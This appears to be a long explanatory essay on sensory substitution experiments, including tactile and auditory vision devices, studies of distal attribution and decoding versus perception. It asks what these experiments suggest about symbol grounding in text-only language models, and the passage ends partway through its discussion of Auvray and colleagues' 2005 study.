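# What sensory substitution studies imply about grounding in text-trained models

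## What are sensory substitution and grounding, and why compare them?

Sensory substitution means using one sense, such as touch or hearing, to take in information that normally arrives through another, such as sight. The equipment that converts the information is called a sensory substitution device. Researchers have built these devices since the late 1960s, mainly to help blind people recognise objects and find their way. Psychologists and philosophers soon took an interest because the devices let them test what perception depends on. However, OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports that people with sensory impairments barely use the devices, either because the design is poor or because using them takes a lot of mental effort.

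In cognitive science and AI research, grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal representation to the thing it is about. Large language models, which learn to write by predicting text, have renewed debate about it. A model may have processed millions of sentences about dogs without ever having had a camera, a microphone or a body, and researchers disagree about whether anything inside such a model is about dogs.

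A blind person using a sensory substitution device receives only buzzes or beeps that the device derives from light, but may still come to perceive objects. A text-only model, which is a language model trained without images, sound, sensor data or control of a body, receives only strings of characters produced by people who live in the world. If the person can perceive objects through such an unusual channel, perhaps the model can learn what words refer to through text. Whether that inference holds matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend within ethical limits, because alignment relies on concepts such as harm, pain and consent.

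### Turning pictures into touch and sound

Paul Bach-y-Rita and four colleagues described the first of the two classic devices in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (*Nature*, 1969). They wanted both a practical aid for blind people and a way to study how the nervous system processes incoming signals. A year later, *Seeing with the skin*, by White, Saunders and colleagues from the same team, described the device more fully. It was a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, arranged in a 20-by-20 grid. The vibrators sat 12 mm apart and covered a patch of skin about 10 inches square. The user aimed a tripod-mounted television camera at the scene by turning two wheels.

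Each vibrator corresponded to one region of the camera's picture, buzzing at 60 Hz if that region was lit and staying still if it was dark. This produced an image of 400 points, and *From Sensory Substitution to Perceptual Supplementation* notes that it had no greys between black and white. A white vertical bar in front of the camera produced a vertical strip of vibration on the back, which moved sideways when the bar did.

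The buzzing on the skin is the proximal stimulation, meaning what reaches the body's receptors or a system's inputs. A user who takes the buzzing to come from a cup on the table is making a distal attribution, which means treating the cause as an object out in the world.

The second device uses sound. In *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations*, the engineer Peter Meijer (1992) presented the system now known as the vOICe (the capitals in the middle stand for "Oh I see"). It reduces a camera picture to 64 by 64 pixels with 16 levels of grey and plays it one column at a time, from left to right. According to the project's website, each scan takes about a second, and a click marks the start of the next. Horizontal position becomes time, height becomes pitch and brightness becomes loudness. The pixels in a column sound together as a chord, and black pixels are silent, so a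 column with 30 black pixels gives a chord of 34 tones, as IEEE Spectrum explained in *sight for sore ears*.

A very small picture shows how this works. Take a grid of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background, with a white diagonal running from bottom left to top right and one grey pixel in the bottom right corner. Each row needs a frequency. One of the formulas in *Image to Sound Mapping*, a page by Meijer, spaces the rows by equal ratios, as a musical scale does:

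f(i) = f_low × (f_high / f_low)^((i − 1) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of rows and i counts them from the bottom. Meijer's 1992 experiments ran from 500 to 5,000 Hz. With three rows, the bottom row gets 500 Hz, the middle row 500 × √10, or about 1,581 Hz, and the top row 5,000 Hz. If the whole scan lasts one second, each column gets a third of it:

| Time | Column | Pixels that are not black | Sound |
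|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 s | left | white at the bottom | loud tone at 500 Hz |
| 0.33 to 0.67 s | middle | white in the middle | loud tone at 1,581 Hz |
| 0.67 to 1 s | right | white at the top, grey at the bottom | loud tone at 5,000 Hz with a softer one at 500 Hz |

The listener hears three rising notes, the last with a faint low note under it. If the listener then turns the camera slightly to the right, everything in the picture moves one column to the left. The 500 Hz tone at the start drops out, the 1,581 Hz tone comes first, and whatever was just outside the frame fills the last third of the one-second sound. Such regularities in how sensory input changes when the perceiver moves are called sensorimotor contingencies.

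Anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the sound to the picture. Meijer did this by computer, sampling the device's output and reconstructing recognisable images from it. This showed that the sound contained the picture, but Meijer left open whether a human listener could extract it. The same gap between what a signal contains and what a receiver can extract comes up with text.

### The symbol grounding problem

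In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than to the people who interpret its output. He was criticizing the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes.

Harnad gives the example of a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up a word and find only more words to look up, without ever reaching what any of them means. Harnad calls this difficult, though perhaps not hopeless, since code-breakers have deciphered ancient languages under similar conditions by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. In the harder version, the learner must acquire a first language from the dictionary. Harnad thinks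 this is impossible, and that a purely symbolic computer program is in the same situation.

Harnad's proposed solution grounds words in the senses. A system would first form internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensory surfaces, and use these copies to tell one horse from another. It would then learn a filter that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, and the word "horse" would name the filter's output. Once enough words were grounded this way, the system could learn more words from definitions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z".

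This solution conflates two kinds of grounding that later writers distinguish. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, identify five uses of "grounding" in the literature, two of which matter most here. Sensorimotor grounding is the connection between a symbol or representation and the system's own sensing and acting. In their example, the concept of football is connected to representations of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. Referential grounding is what makes a representation about a particular thing or kind of thing in the world. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both about the city, although the map has never sensed anything.

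Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding cannot solve Harnad's problem by itself, because it links one representation inside the system to another. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do over their lifetimes, and a neural network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's word for "football" would have every sensory and motor link it could need, but the network would have dealt only with recordings. Harnad would not readily accept this separation between sensorimotor links and links to the world, since in his 1990 account the link between a sensory representation and its object is simply causal and needs no further explanation.

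In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière name two conditions for referential grounding, neither of which explicitly requires eyes or hands. First, a state of the system must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long and indirect chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because carrying the information helped the system succeed.

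### How a text-only model learns

A text-only model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of calculation that revise each one using the tokens before it. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the standard measure of error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. No one supplies the words' meanings, but words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "red" lies nearer to "orange" than to most other words. When relations among vectors match relations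 among the things the words stand for, such as the similarities among colours, the match is called a structural correspondence.

The leading models of 2026 are multimodal, which means that they take in or produce images, sound, sensor data or actions as well as text. They also work as agents that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. Some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics, a type of model trained on images, language and records of the robot's posture and movements. Conclusions about text-only models therefore do not automatically apply to the systems people now use. Text-only models are useful as a test case because whatever grasp they have of "heavy" or "hurt" must have come from language. When a model has learned from text, pictures and actions together, it is hard to tell which of them gave it that grasp.

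### The argument and its rival

The case for taking sensory substitution as evidence about text-only models can be set out in five steps.

1. An unusual input channel can support perception of objects.
2. What matters is the structure the channel carries, whichever sense organ it arrives through.
3. Human-written text carries enough of that structure.
4. The receiver does not need to control the sensor.
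5. So training on text can ground concepts.

Step 5, the last step, is false by definition if "ground" means sensorimotor grounding, because a text-only model has no sense organs or muscles. The argument is worth examining only if "ground" means referential grounding. Even then, it jumps from perceiving objects, which is what the devices test, to having concepts that refer to them. The people who sat in Bach-y-Rita's chair could already talk and think about cups and telephones before they used it. In terms of Harnad's dictionary, they were learning a second language, whereas a text-only model is learning its first.

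Steps 1 and 2 come from the devices. Bach-y-Rita summarizes the reasoning in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*: "We see with our brain, not our eyes." In normal vision, the retina converts the image into nerve pulses and only those pulses travel further, so in principle the skin could supply pulses that do the same job. Users' experience with the original array fits this idea. The gap down the middle of the grid was at least twice as wide as the other gaps, but none of the users noticed it, and a stripe crossing it seemed to them to move smoothly. Deroy and Auvray (2012) disagree even with these first steps. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, they argue that using a device is closer to reading than to perceiving, and that it builds on perceptual abilities the user already has.

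Structure alone also doesn't determine what the signals represent. If Meijer had reversed one rule, so that low notes stood for high positions, the three sounds in the table would depict a falling diagonal with a grey pixel at the top right. Which picture is correct depends on the camera and the conversion rule. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, and that some link to the world has to pick out the one that fits it.

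Defenders of step 3 say that text has such a link, because people who live in the world wrote it. The closest published version of the whole argument is Yetman's *Text as a source of perceptual signal* (2025). Light, pressure waves and airborne chemicals let suitably equipped creatures perceive their surroundings. Yetman argues that human text carries enough information to be another possible source of perception, and that recent language models are suitable receivers. Yetman concludes that symbols can be grounded without a second input channel, but does not conclude that the models perceive anything. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that grounding requires only the right patterns of words occurring together, caused in the right way.

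*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen with an argument for step 4 based on ordinary human reference. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having perceived it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. Models trained on that community's writing may acquire the ability to refer to things in much the same way.

In the rival argument, the devices work but step 3 or step 4 is false. The best-known case against step 3 is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment about an octopus. A very clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. It has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it could not have learned what "coconut" means from the pattern of signals.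 They also predicted that it would fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Their claim about meaning does not depend on this prediction, which now looks wrong because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models give plausible answers to such questions.

Step 4 has been disputed since the first experiments, when White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a signal to a stable outside world if and only if it shifts in precise correlation with their own movements of the sensor. Harnad (2025) makes a broader version of this objection to language models in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He argues that grounding requires the ability to do things with the objects that words refer to, learned by trial and error with correction, and that receiving inputs from those objects is not enough. His answer to the Andromeda case is that people can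 learn words from definitions once they have directly grounded a small core vocabulary, perhaps as few as 1,000 words, but a text-only model has not grounded even those. On this view, a model can still explain a new word to a person, as a dictionary can, because only the learner needs the grounding.

Sources differ on how widely the sceptical position is held. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls it the most commonly accepted one, while *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The answer may also differ between concepts. In a debate on the question, *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) proposed that a system without senses could think about mathematics,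 logic and itself, but could have only a partial understanding of redness or of how to ride a bike.

Denying step 3 requires different evidence from denying step 4. Device experiments can test step 4 directly, because an experimenter can fix the camera in place or hand it to someone else and see whether the user still perceives objects. They are much less useful for testing step 3, because every device user has had a camera pointed at the scene, whereas a text-only model gets only what people chose to write down.

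## Do trained users perceive objects or decode signals?

The argument from sensory substitution to text-only models starts from the claim that an unusual channel can support perception of objects. Trained users can find a cup or walk around a chair with the devices, but researchers disagree about how they do it. Someone who hears three rising notes from the vOICe and says "a diagonal line" may be perceiving the line, or may only know that rising notes stand for diagonals, as a telegraph operator knows that three short clicks stand for the letter S. If the devices only let users decode signals in this way, they do not show that an unusual channel can support perception.

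Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, lists five descriptions of what a trained user might have gained:

1. Extended touch or hearing: the stimulated sense now picks up things that were out of its reach. A user of the vibrating chair would literally feel the shape of a telephone across the room.
2. Restored vision: the user sees again, at least to some extent.
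3. A new sense: the user's experiences belong neither to sight nor to the sense that the device stimulates.
4. Mental imagery: the user turns the signal into an accurate mental picture of the surroundings.
5. Fast inference: the user quickly reasons from the signal to what must be there.

Extended touch, restored vision and a new sense would all count as perception, while fast inference would be decoding. Mental imagery is hard to classify, because a person can accurately picture a room from a friend's description without perceiving it. Philosophers have mostly argued about which sense is involved. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë hold that users of the touch devices perceive in a way that resembles vision, while others, such as Ned Block, hold that they are still using touch. This dispute matters little for the comparison with language models, since both sides assume that users perceive.

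Briscoe warns that the answer may depend on the device and the user's history. A blindfolded sighted person, or someone who went blind as an adult, may be able to visualise what the device picks up, but someone blind from birth may not. Nearly all the participants in the experiments below were sighted.

### Using a device to guide action

Perception lets people fit their actions to their surroundings, which often means judging those surroundings against their own size. In *Sensory substitution* (2019), de Paz, Travieso and colleagues asked 60 blindfolded people to judge whether they could walk through a gap. Each wore an elastic band around the abdomen with two rows of 12 small motors. In the test trials the wall and the gap existed only in a computer. Cameras tracked the person's body, and the computer set each motor according to the distance of the wall straight ahead of it:

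vibration (% of maximum) = 100 − 0.25 × distance in cm

A motor facing a wall 1 metre away ran at 75% of full strength, and a motor facing the gap stayed still. Participants had 30 seconds to move and turn in front of each gap, then had to say whether they could walk through it without turning their shoulders. The gaps were 30 to 90 cm wide. Participants had only seven practice trials, and the experimenters never said whether an answer was right.

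For each person, de Paz and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers, which gives the probability of a "yes" for a gap of width x:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The probability is one half when x = −a/b, and the researchers took this as the width where the person's answer changes from no to yes. This width averaged 47.6 cm for people with narrow shoulders and 53.9 cm for people with wide ones. When they divided each gap by the person's shoulder width, the difference between the groups disappeared, and the average turning point was 1.22 shoulder widths. An older study by Warren and Whang found 1.16 for people judging gaps by eye, which was not significantly different from 1.22 (p = 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 times in 100). These figures leave out 11 of the 60 participants, whose answers did not fit the curve well.

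People who had spent a few minutes with a vibrating band judged gaps relative to their own bodies, much as sighted people do. Decoding could produce the same result, because people know roughly how much room they need, and someone who had worked out that a gap was half a metre wide could compare the two. Participants could also judge a gap by how far they turned, since a wider gap required a larger turn before the band picked up its edges. De Paz and colleagues could not tell whether the judgments came from the vibration, the turning or both, and they do not claim to have refuted theories on which perceivers infer what is there. Participants also never had to walk through a gap, so the experiment tested only their judgments about action.

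Picking something up is a more direct test. In *A direct comparison of sound and vibration as sources of stimulation* (2023), de Paz and Travieso gave 30 blindfolded sighted people a glove that produces one signal for the thumb and another for the index finger, each getting stronger as that finger gets closer to whatever it is pointing at. One group felt the signals as vibrations on the two fingers, another heard them as sounds (the thumb's in the left ear and the index finger's in the right), and a third had both. Participants reached for cylinders of different diameters, at different distances and angles, and 84% of their grasps were correct. The groups were equally successful, though the people with both signals moved more precisely and confidently.

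Sound and vibration worked equally well, which supports the idea that success depends on the structure a channel carries, whichever sense organ it arrives through. To make the comparison fair, De Paz and Travieso first had 40 people rate the strength of both kinds of signal, and found that people told the levels apart about equally well in each. They also designed the glove for a single task, following advice from Jack Loomis and colleagues to work out what information a task requires and then find a signal that can carry it. Loomis's group had concluded that general-purpose devices, which try to convey a whole scene, have failed to fully replace vision. A glove that conveys two distances can help its wearer grasp cylinders very well without providing anything like a view of the table.

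### What a good score leaves open

A score of 84% measures how often people answered correctly, not how they did it. Meijer's computer reconstructed recognisable pictures from the vOICe's sounds by calculation, and nobody supposes that it perceived the scene. People can also decode the sounds by rule, though more slowly. Briscoe cites experiments by Kim and Zatorre in which blindfolded people identified images from the vOICe's sounds at better than chance before any training, as long as someone had explained the conversion rules to them. It is hard to see how they could have done this except by applying the rules. Practice makes such decoding faster and more reliable, so a trained person who decodes the sounds could score as well as one who perceives objects through them.

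Poor scores do not show that trained users are decoding signals rather than perceiving objects. A person looking through thick fog still sees what is there, despite making many mistakes about it.

Language models raise the same difficulty, since a sensible answer about coconut catapults doesn't settle whether anything in the model refers to coconuts. In both cases it helps to look beyond the number of right answers, for example at what happens when the set-up changes, where the person thinks the object is, or whether they can ignore it.

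### Does the skill survive a change of device?

Someone who had merely memorised which signal goes with which response should be lost when the signals change. Someone who has learned to locate the object should cope. Bilal, Bongers and Jacobs (2026), in *Specificity and flexibility in sensory substitution*, tested this with a glove much like the one in the cylinder experiment. A motor on the back of a finger vibrated when that finger pointed at a Lego block less than 45 cm away. Its strength depended on the distance d in centimetres:

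V = 40 + 60 × ((45 − d) / 45)³

V is a percentage of the maximum. It is 40% at 45 cm, which people can barely feel, and about 82% at 5 cm, so most of the change comes in the last part of the reach.

Fifty-eight blindfolded students reached for the block. Half practised for 48 trials with vibration on the index finger only, and half with vibration on the index finger and thumb. Everyone took a 12-trial test in each mode before and after practice. People did better on average with two fingers than with one, but both groups improved substantially in both modes, including the one they had not practised. Bilal and colleagues conclude that practice in either mode improves the same underlying skill. In their view, the block's position is fixed by the relation between the pointing and the vibration, not by either alone, and this relation follows from geometry that is the same for every finger.

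That rules out a memorised list of signals and responses, but not much else. Someone decoding the signals who has learned that a buzz means "you are pointing at it" and a stronger buzz means "it is closer" can apply the rule to any finger. Some of the improvement may also have had nothing to do with the glove. Every participant practised, so there was no group to show how much people improve just from taking the tests. Participants could also have learned that the block was always about 40 cm to the left of the starting position.

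### Where the object seems to be

After training, some users of touch devices stop reporting the buzzing on their skin and report distant objects instead. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* calls this onset of distal attribution an "experiential shift". Bach-y-Rita and colleagues observed in 1969 that the information seemed to participants to come "from in front of the camera".

The most famous description is from Guarniero, a philosophy student who trained with the vibrating chair and wrote about it in 1974. Soon after learning to scan with the camera, Guarniero became less and less aware of the pins vibrating on the skin. Objects came to have a top and bottom and a left and right side, but no depth, as if on a flat surface. Deroy and Auvray complain that philosophers have relied heavily on this one report, and that a philosophy student is hardly a naive participant.

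The change also seems to take time. Bach-y-Rita's early participants had 20 to 40 hours of training, and one had 150. *The Unfolding Space Glove* (2022) describes a newer device worn on the hand. After two hours with it, users said nothing that clearly indicated distal attribution, though their comments suggested they were starting to locate things in space.

Reports like these are hard to use as evidence, because a person who knows that a cup is causing the buzzing may say "there is a cup in front of me" whether or not the experience has changed. Siegle and Warren checked such reports against performance in an experiment they presented in 2007 as *Distance perception in visual-to-tactile sensory substitution* and published in 2010.

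Their device was about as simple as a sensory substitution device can be, with one light sensor on the index finger and one small motor on the back. The motor was on when the finger pointed at a light and off otherwise, so a single buzz carried no information about how far away the light was.

A user can still find the distance by moving. Suppose the finger points straight ahead at the light. The user moves the hand 30 cm to the right and finds that the finger has to turn to the left by some angle θ before the motor buzzes again. The light's distance is then

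d = 30 cm / tan θ

If the finger had to turn 17 degrees, the light is about 1 metre away, and if it had to turn 11 degrees, the light is about 1.5 metres away. This is triangulation, which surveyors do on paper. Users of the device may do a similar calculation in their heads, or they may just come to perceive the light at a certain distance.

Thirty-one sighted people each sat blindfolded and explored for two minutes while a fluorescent light stood somewhere along a 1.93-metre track. The experimenters then removed the light, and the participant, now able to see, steered a remote-controlled target to where it had been. Participants did this 60 times over two sessions. The experimenters did not tell them how close they had come or what produced the signal.

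The two groups differed only in their instructions. Siegle and Warren told 11 people to attend to what their own bodies were doing, such as the angle of the arm, and to triangulate consciously. They told the other 20 to ignore these things, which directed their attention to the light itself. The people who attended to the light were more accurate and more consistent in their last 20 trials than in their first 20, and some ended up about as accurate as people doing the task by eye. Those who triangulated consciously did not improve in the same way. The difference in improvement was statistically significant for both error size (p = 0.033) and error spread (p = 0.023).

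Siegle and Warren also asked people how solid the light felt. Those who gave higher ratings made smaller errors (p = 0.0005), and those who said they had paid more attention to their arms made larger ones (p = 0.039).

Siegle and Warren then changed the set-up for another 30 trials. Eleven participants moved the sensor to the index finger of the other hand. Nine others sat with their bodies turned by 90 degrees, so that a given arm angle no longer corresponded to the same distance. Neither change significantly affected accuracy, and the participants who switched hands were still clearly more accurate than in their first 20 trials.

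Siegle and Warren conclude that device users perceive distant objects rather than just reasoning about them from what they feel. Their comparison of two groups given different instructions is stronger evidence than the grasping studies, because both groups had the same signal and the same geometry to work with. If using the device depended on deliberate calculation, the group told to calculate should have done at least as well as the other, but it did worse.

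Still, the result is evidence against slow, deliberate decoding but not against fluent decoding. Paying attention to the mechanics of a practised skill often makes performance worse. Fluent readers read worse when they attend to the shape of each letter, but this does not show that reading is a way of perceiving what the text describes. The link between accuracy and the sense of a solid object could also run in either direction, since people who find the task easy may come to feel that a solid object is there. The transfer tests had only 11 and 9 participants, so Siegle and Warren could have missed a moderate drop in accuracy.

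"Inference" also has two meanings in this debate. The fast inference that Briscoe lists among the five descriptions is something the user does in thought. But Briscoe also describes distal attribution itself as the result of an inference, which the user's perceptual systems make unconsciously. Many causes could produce the same pattern on the skin, and the brain has to settle on the most probable one. For touch, it normally considers only things in contact with the body, while for vision it considers arrangements of objects at a distance. A user of the vibrating chair starts to experience objects across the room when the evidence makes a distant scene more probable than something pressing on the back. Briscoe and the defenders of sensorimotor contingencies disagree about why moving the camera helps. If Briscoe is right about the inference, sighted people's brains also infer objects from signals,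 so critics of the perceptual view have to argue that device users do it in the wrong way, by thinking it through or by applying a learned code.

### Can users ignore what the device presents?

Perception is hard to switch off. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines lie across two converging lines, like sleepers on a railway track, and the one nearer to where the converging lines would meet looks longer. It still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. If trained users perceive objects through a device, what they perceive should be similarly hard to ignore.

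Some evidence suggests that trained users perceive objects. Briscoe notes that trained users of the vibrating chair flinched when the image of an approaching object expanded on their backs. That sounds like perception, though a sudden spread of vibration might make an untrained person flinch too. *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device* (Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray, 2021) cites earlier findings that trained users of sound devices are susceptible to the Ponzo illusion and recognise objects whatever their size, position or orientation. A person calculating lengths from pitches and timings has no obvious reason to fall for the illusion, but someone who turned the sounds into a mental picture might, so this evidence does not separate perception from imagery.

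Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues ran a more controlled test, adapted from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They take longer to say "blue" when the blue letters spell "red", because they cannot help reading the word. In the adapted version, people heard one of four vOICe sounds, each made from a white line at a different slant, and pressed a key to show which sound it was. A line irrelevant to the task appeared on a screen at the same moment, and its slant either matched the sound or did not.

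Thirty-two sighted people took the test twice, a few days apart. In between, half of them trained with the vOICe for three hours, matching sounds to pictures, pointing at a black circle and identifying the slant of lines. The trained group identified these shares of the sounds correctly:

| | No line on screen | Matching line | Different line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.5% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
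| After training | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.5% |

Before training, the lines made no difference. Afterwards, a matching line did not help, but a line with the wrong slant lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points compared with no line. Each person had 60 trials of this kind, so that is about three extra mistakes per person.

The researchers ruled out two simple explanations. Participants' mistakes did not follow the slant of the line they saw, as they would have if participants had sometimes answered according to the line instead of the sound. People naturally associate rising pitch with rising lines, but this association affected only the speed of their answers, and did so equally before and after training.

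The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The untrained group showed no interference in either session, as expected, but the direct test of whether the two groups differed fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The wrong line did not slow people down. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues think this may be because they had told everyone to put accuracy before speed. They also leave open whether the interference occurs in perception or in later thinking. Still, the experiment suggests that after only three hours of training, the sound of a slanted line brings something to mind that can clash with the sight of another line.

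The trained participants also rated the experience of using the device on scales from 1 to 5, giving it an average of 4.8 for resembling hearing, 3.5 for vision and 3.6 for sonar. For people with good hearing, it was more like vision when they were recognising shapes and more like sonar when they were locating things. People who were better at telling sounds apart also did better in training (a correlation of 0.70). None of Briscoe's descriptions fits this mixture neatly.

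A deeper problem with using this test to show that device users perceive objects is that a learned code can become just as hard to ignore as a perceived object. The Stroop effect itself depends on reading printed words, a code that people spend years learning. By adulthood, they cannot look at a familiar word without reading it.

### Is using a device like reading?

Deroy and Auvray think sensory substitution is best compared to reading. A child learning to read can usually understand speech already, and learns to get from marks on a page to familiar spoken words, and from those to their meanings. So reading is a second route to those meanings, and it depends on the first. Deroy and Auvray argue that a vOICe user who already knows what bottles are learns to get from a pattern of sound to a bottle in the same way. They call this vertical integration because the new skill builds on the existing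 senses instead of being another sense alongside them.

One reason to doubt that trained users perceive objects as sighted people do is that their performance is limited. They are slower and less accurate than people using sight, touch or hearing in the ordinary way, and they need more effort. As of 2012, no one had shown that device users could follow several moving objects at once, as sighted people can.

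Infants learn to see without lessons, but experimenters usually explain to device users how the code works. Users of a device that stimulates the tongue take about eight hours to become reasonably competent. People also identify new objects faster when the objects belong to a category they trained on, so what they learn generalizes by meaning. The skill is still fragile, and an unfamiliar object can turn back into noise, as a hard word turns back into a string of letters for a beginning reader.

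Deroy and Auvray also make an argument specific to hearing. When an object changes shape, it looks and feels different, but its sound doesn't normally change in a way that would let a listener work out the new shape. A vOICe user can therefore get from sound to shape only by learning an arbitrary translation. Deroy and Auvray accept that the comparison works less well for the vibrating chair, where a circle in front of the camera produces a circle on the skin.

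The reading account fits the experiments above well. Practised readers do not work out each word from its letters, and they read without trying to. Deroy and Auvray would therefore expect trained users to do better when they stop attending to the signal, as Siegle and Warren found, and to find the sounds hard to ignore, as in the Stroop-like test.

Some of Deroy and Auvray's evidence is less convincing. They acknowledge that touch resolves much less spatial detail than sight, but insist that having to learn a code imposes a further limit that better equipment will not remove. Users are slow and have to make an effort, but this is to be expected from a coarse signal after a few hours' practice. The signal would slow users down even if they were perceiving objects, so their slowness is no reason to prefer Deroy and Auvray's account.

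The evidence from training has a similar weakness. Users can improve without anyone explaining the code, and Deroy and Auvray reply that children sometimes work out letters for themselves or memorise whole words by sight. That is true, but if their comparison with reading fits both taught and untaught users, it gains no support from the fact that experimenters usually teach the code. Perception can also require learning. People who gain their sight after being blind from birth can see shapes but cannot immediately match them with the shapes they feel.

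Bach-y-Rita's reasoning suggests a reply to the argument about arbitrary codes. The retina's nerve pulses are also a code, which the brain had to inherit or learn a way of using. If perceiving through a code were impossible, nobody would perceive anything. Deroy and Auvray can still point out that vOICe users meet the code late in life, often as rules that someone has explained, and that they already know a lot about objects.

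The largest difference between a device and a page is that the device's signal depends on the particular object in front of the camera. The signal from a cup changes when the cup or the camera moves, while the word "cup" stays the same when the cup or the reader moves. Siegle and Warren's participants could find the distance of the light only because of this link between signal and object. Deroy and Auvray mention that readers deal with linguistic objects and device users with material ones, but they treat this as a limit of the analogy between reading and using a device. For the question of whether users perceive, it looks more like a reason to doubt the analogy.

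The answer probably depends on the task. When people use a device to locate something and can move the sensor as they do so, the evidence favours perception, or at least something much closer to it than deliberate decoding. When they use the vOICe to recognise what something is, they rely more on prior knowledge, and the comparison with reading is a good one. Deroy and Auvray suggest studying users' mistakes, which would be more informative than their scores. Readers often fail to notice that "jugde" is misspelled, because they recognise the word as a whole. If experienced vOICe users recognise a familiar bottle in a similar way, they should miss a small reversed feature in its sound. They might still piece together an unfamiliar object feature by feature, as beginners read letter by letter.

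If using a device is like reading, success depends on earlier encounters with objects such as bottles and cups, and text-only models have had none. The most informative users are therefore those who have the least prior knowledge to draw on, such as people who have never seen and have not been told what the signals mean.

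## How much depends on what users already have?

A device might teach its user that there are objects out in space, or it might only connect a new signal to objects and spaces the user already knows about. Most experiments cannot distinguish between these, because participants hear about the device beforehand and know there is an object to find.

### Users who know nothing about the device

In 1986, Epstein, Bach-y-Rita and two colleagues blindfolded people, put a camera on each person's head and converted its picture into vibration on one finger. They told participants only that an unfamiliar device would deliver stimulation, then had them rate several explanations of what was happening. Participants noticed that the vibration depended on their own movements, but they never came to think that a distant object was causing it.

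Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, thought this test was too strict. Epstein's team had counted only the true explanation as distal attribution, although the others may also have involved an outside cause. Auvray's team therefore split distal attribution into coupling (the stimulation depends on my movements), object (something outside me is causing it) and space (that thing has a position, which can change relative to mine).

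Sixty students put on blindfolds before entering a dark room, knowing only that they would hear unfamiliar sounds and rate explanations for them. The experimenters gave each student headphones with a webcam hidden on top. The device, called the Vibe, divides the camera picture into 200 patches and gives each its own tone. It encodes brightness and height as the vOICe does, but it plays all the patches at once and uses the balance between the two ears to show how far left or right each patch is.

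There were five groups of 12:

- One group moved a lever with a glowing cube on the end.
- One group could not touch the cube, which stood on a table in front of them, and could only move their heads and bodies.
- One group used the lever with six small lights on the wall behind it.
- One group held a glowing juggling ball.
- One group heard recordings of earlier participants' sounds, which did not match their own movements.

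Participants spent 15 minutes making set movements of the head and arm and five minutes exploring freely. They then scored seven explanations from 0 (not plausible) to 10 (certain). Afterwards they repeated the movements, held a sheet of cardboard in front of their faces, moved it up and down so that it sometimes blocked the light, and scored the explanations again. The average scores were:

| Explanation | Components | Live sound, before cardboard | Live sound, after | Recordings, before | Recordings, after |
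|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A camera films a glowing object and the picture becomes sound (true) | coupling, object, space | 5.2 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| I am moving in front of an object in virtual reality, and its image becomes sound | coupling, object, space | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| My movements control a musical instrument | coupling, object | 5.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Sensors turn the positions of my head and hand directly into sound | coupling | 6.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
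| The experimenter changes the sound as I move | coupling | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| An object in front of me makes sounds unrelated to my movements | object | 1.3 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| A computer plays random sounds | none | 1.6 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 8.4 |

People whose movements changed the sound clearly noticed this, and people who heard recordings noticed that their movements made no difference. But before the cardboard was introduced, the live groups favoured the explanation about sensors, which involves no outside object. This was sensible, because in a dark room with one light, the positions of the head and hand determine the sound, so everything they had heard was consistent with that explanation.

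To score each component, Auvray and colleagues took the average rating of the explanations that include it and subtracted the average rating of the others. The result can range from −10 to 10. For the object component in the live groups before the cardboard, this gives

(5.2 + 5.3 + 5.8 + 1.3) / 4 − (6.5 + 3.9 + 1.6) / 3 = 4.4 − 4.0 = 0.4

Coupling scored 3.9 and space 1.4. These scores are only a rough guide, because space scored higher than object even though the researchers define space as the possible positions of an object.

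The cardboard led people to favour the true explanation. It helped most in the group that could not touch the cube, where the true explanation rose from third place (5.4) to first (7.8) and the object score rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The object score did not change significantly in any other group. People holding the ball gained little from the cardboard, probably because they already connected the sound with the ball.

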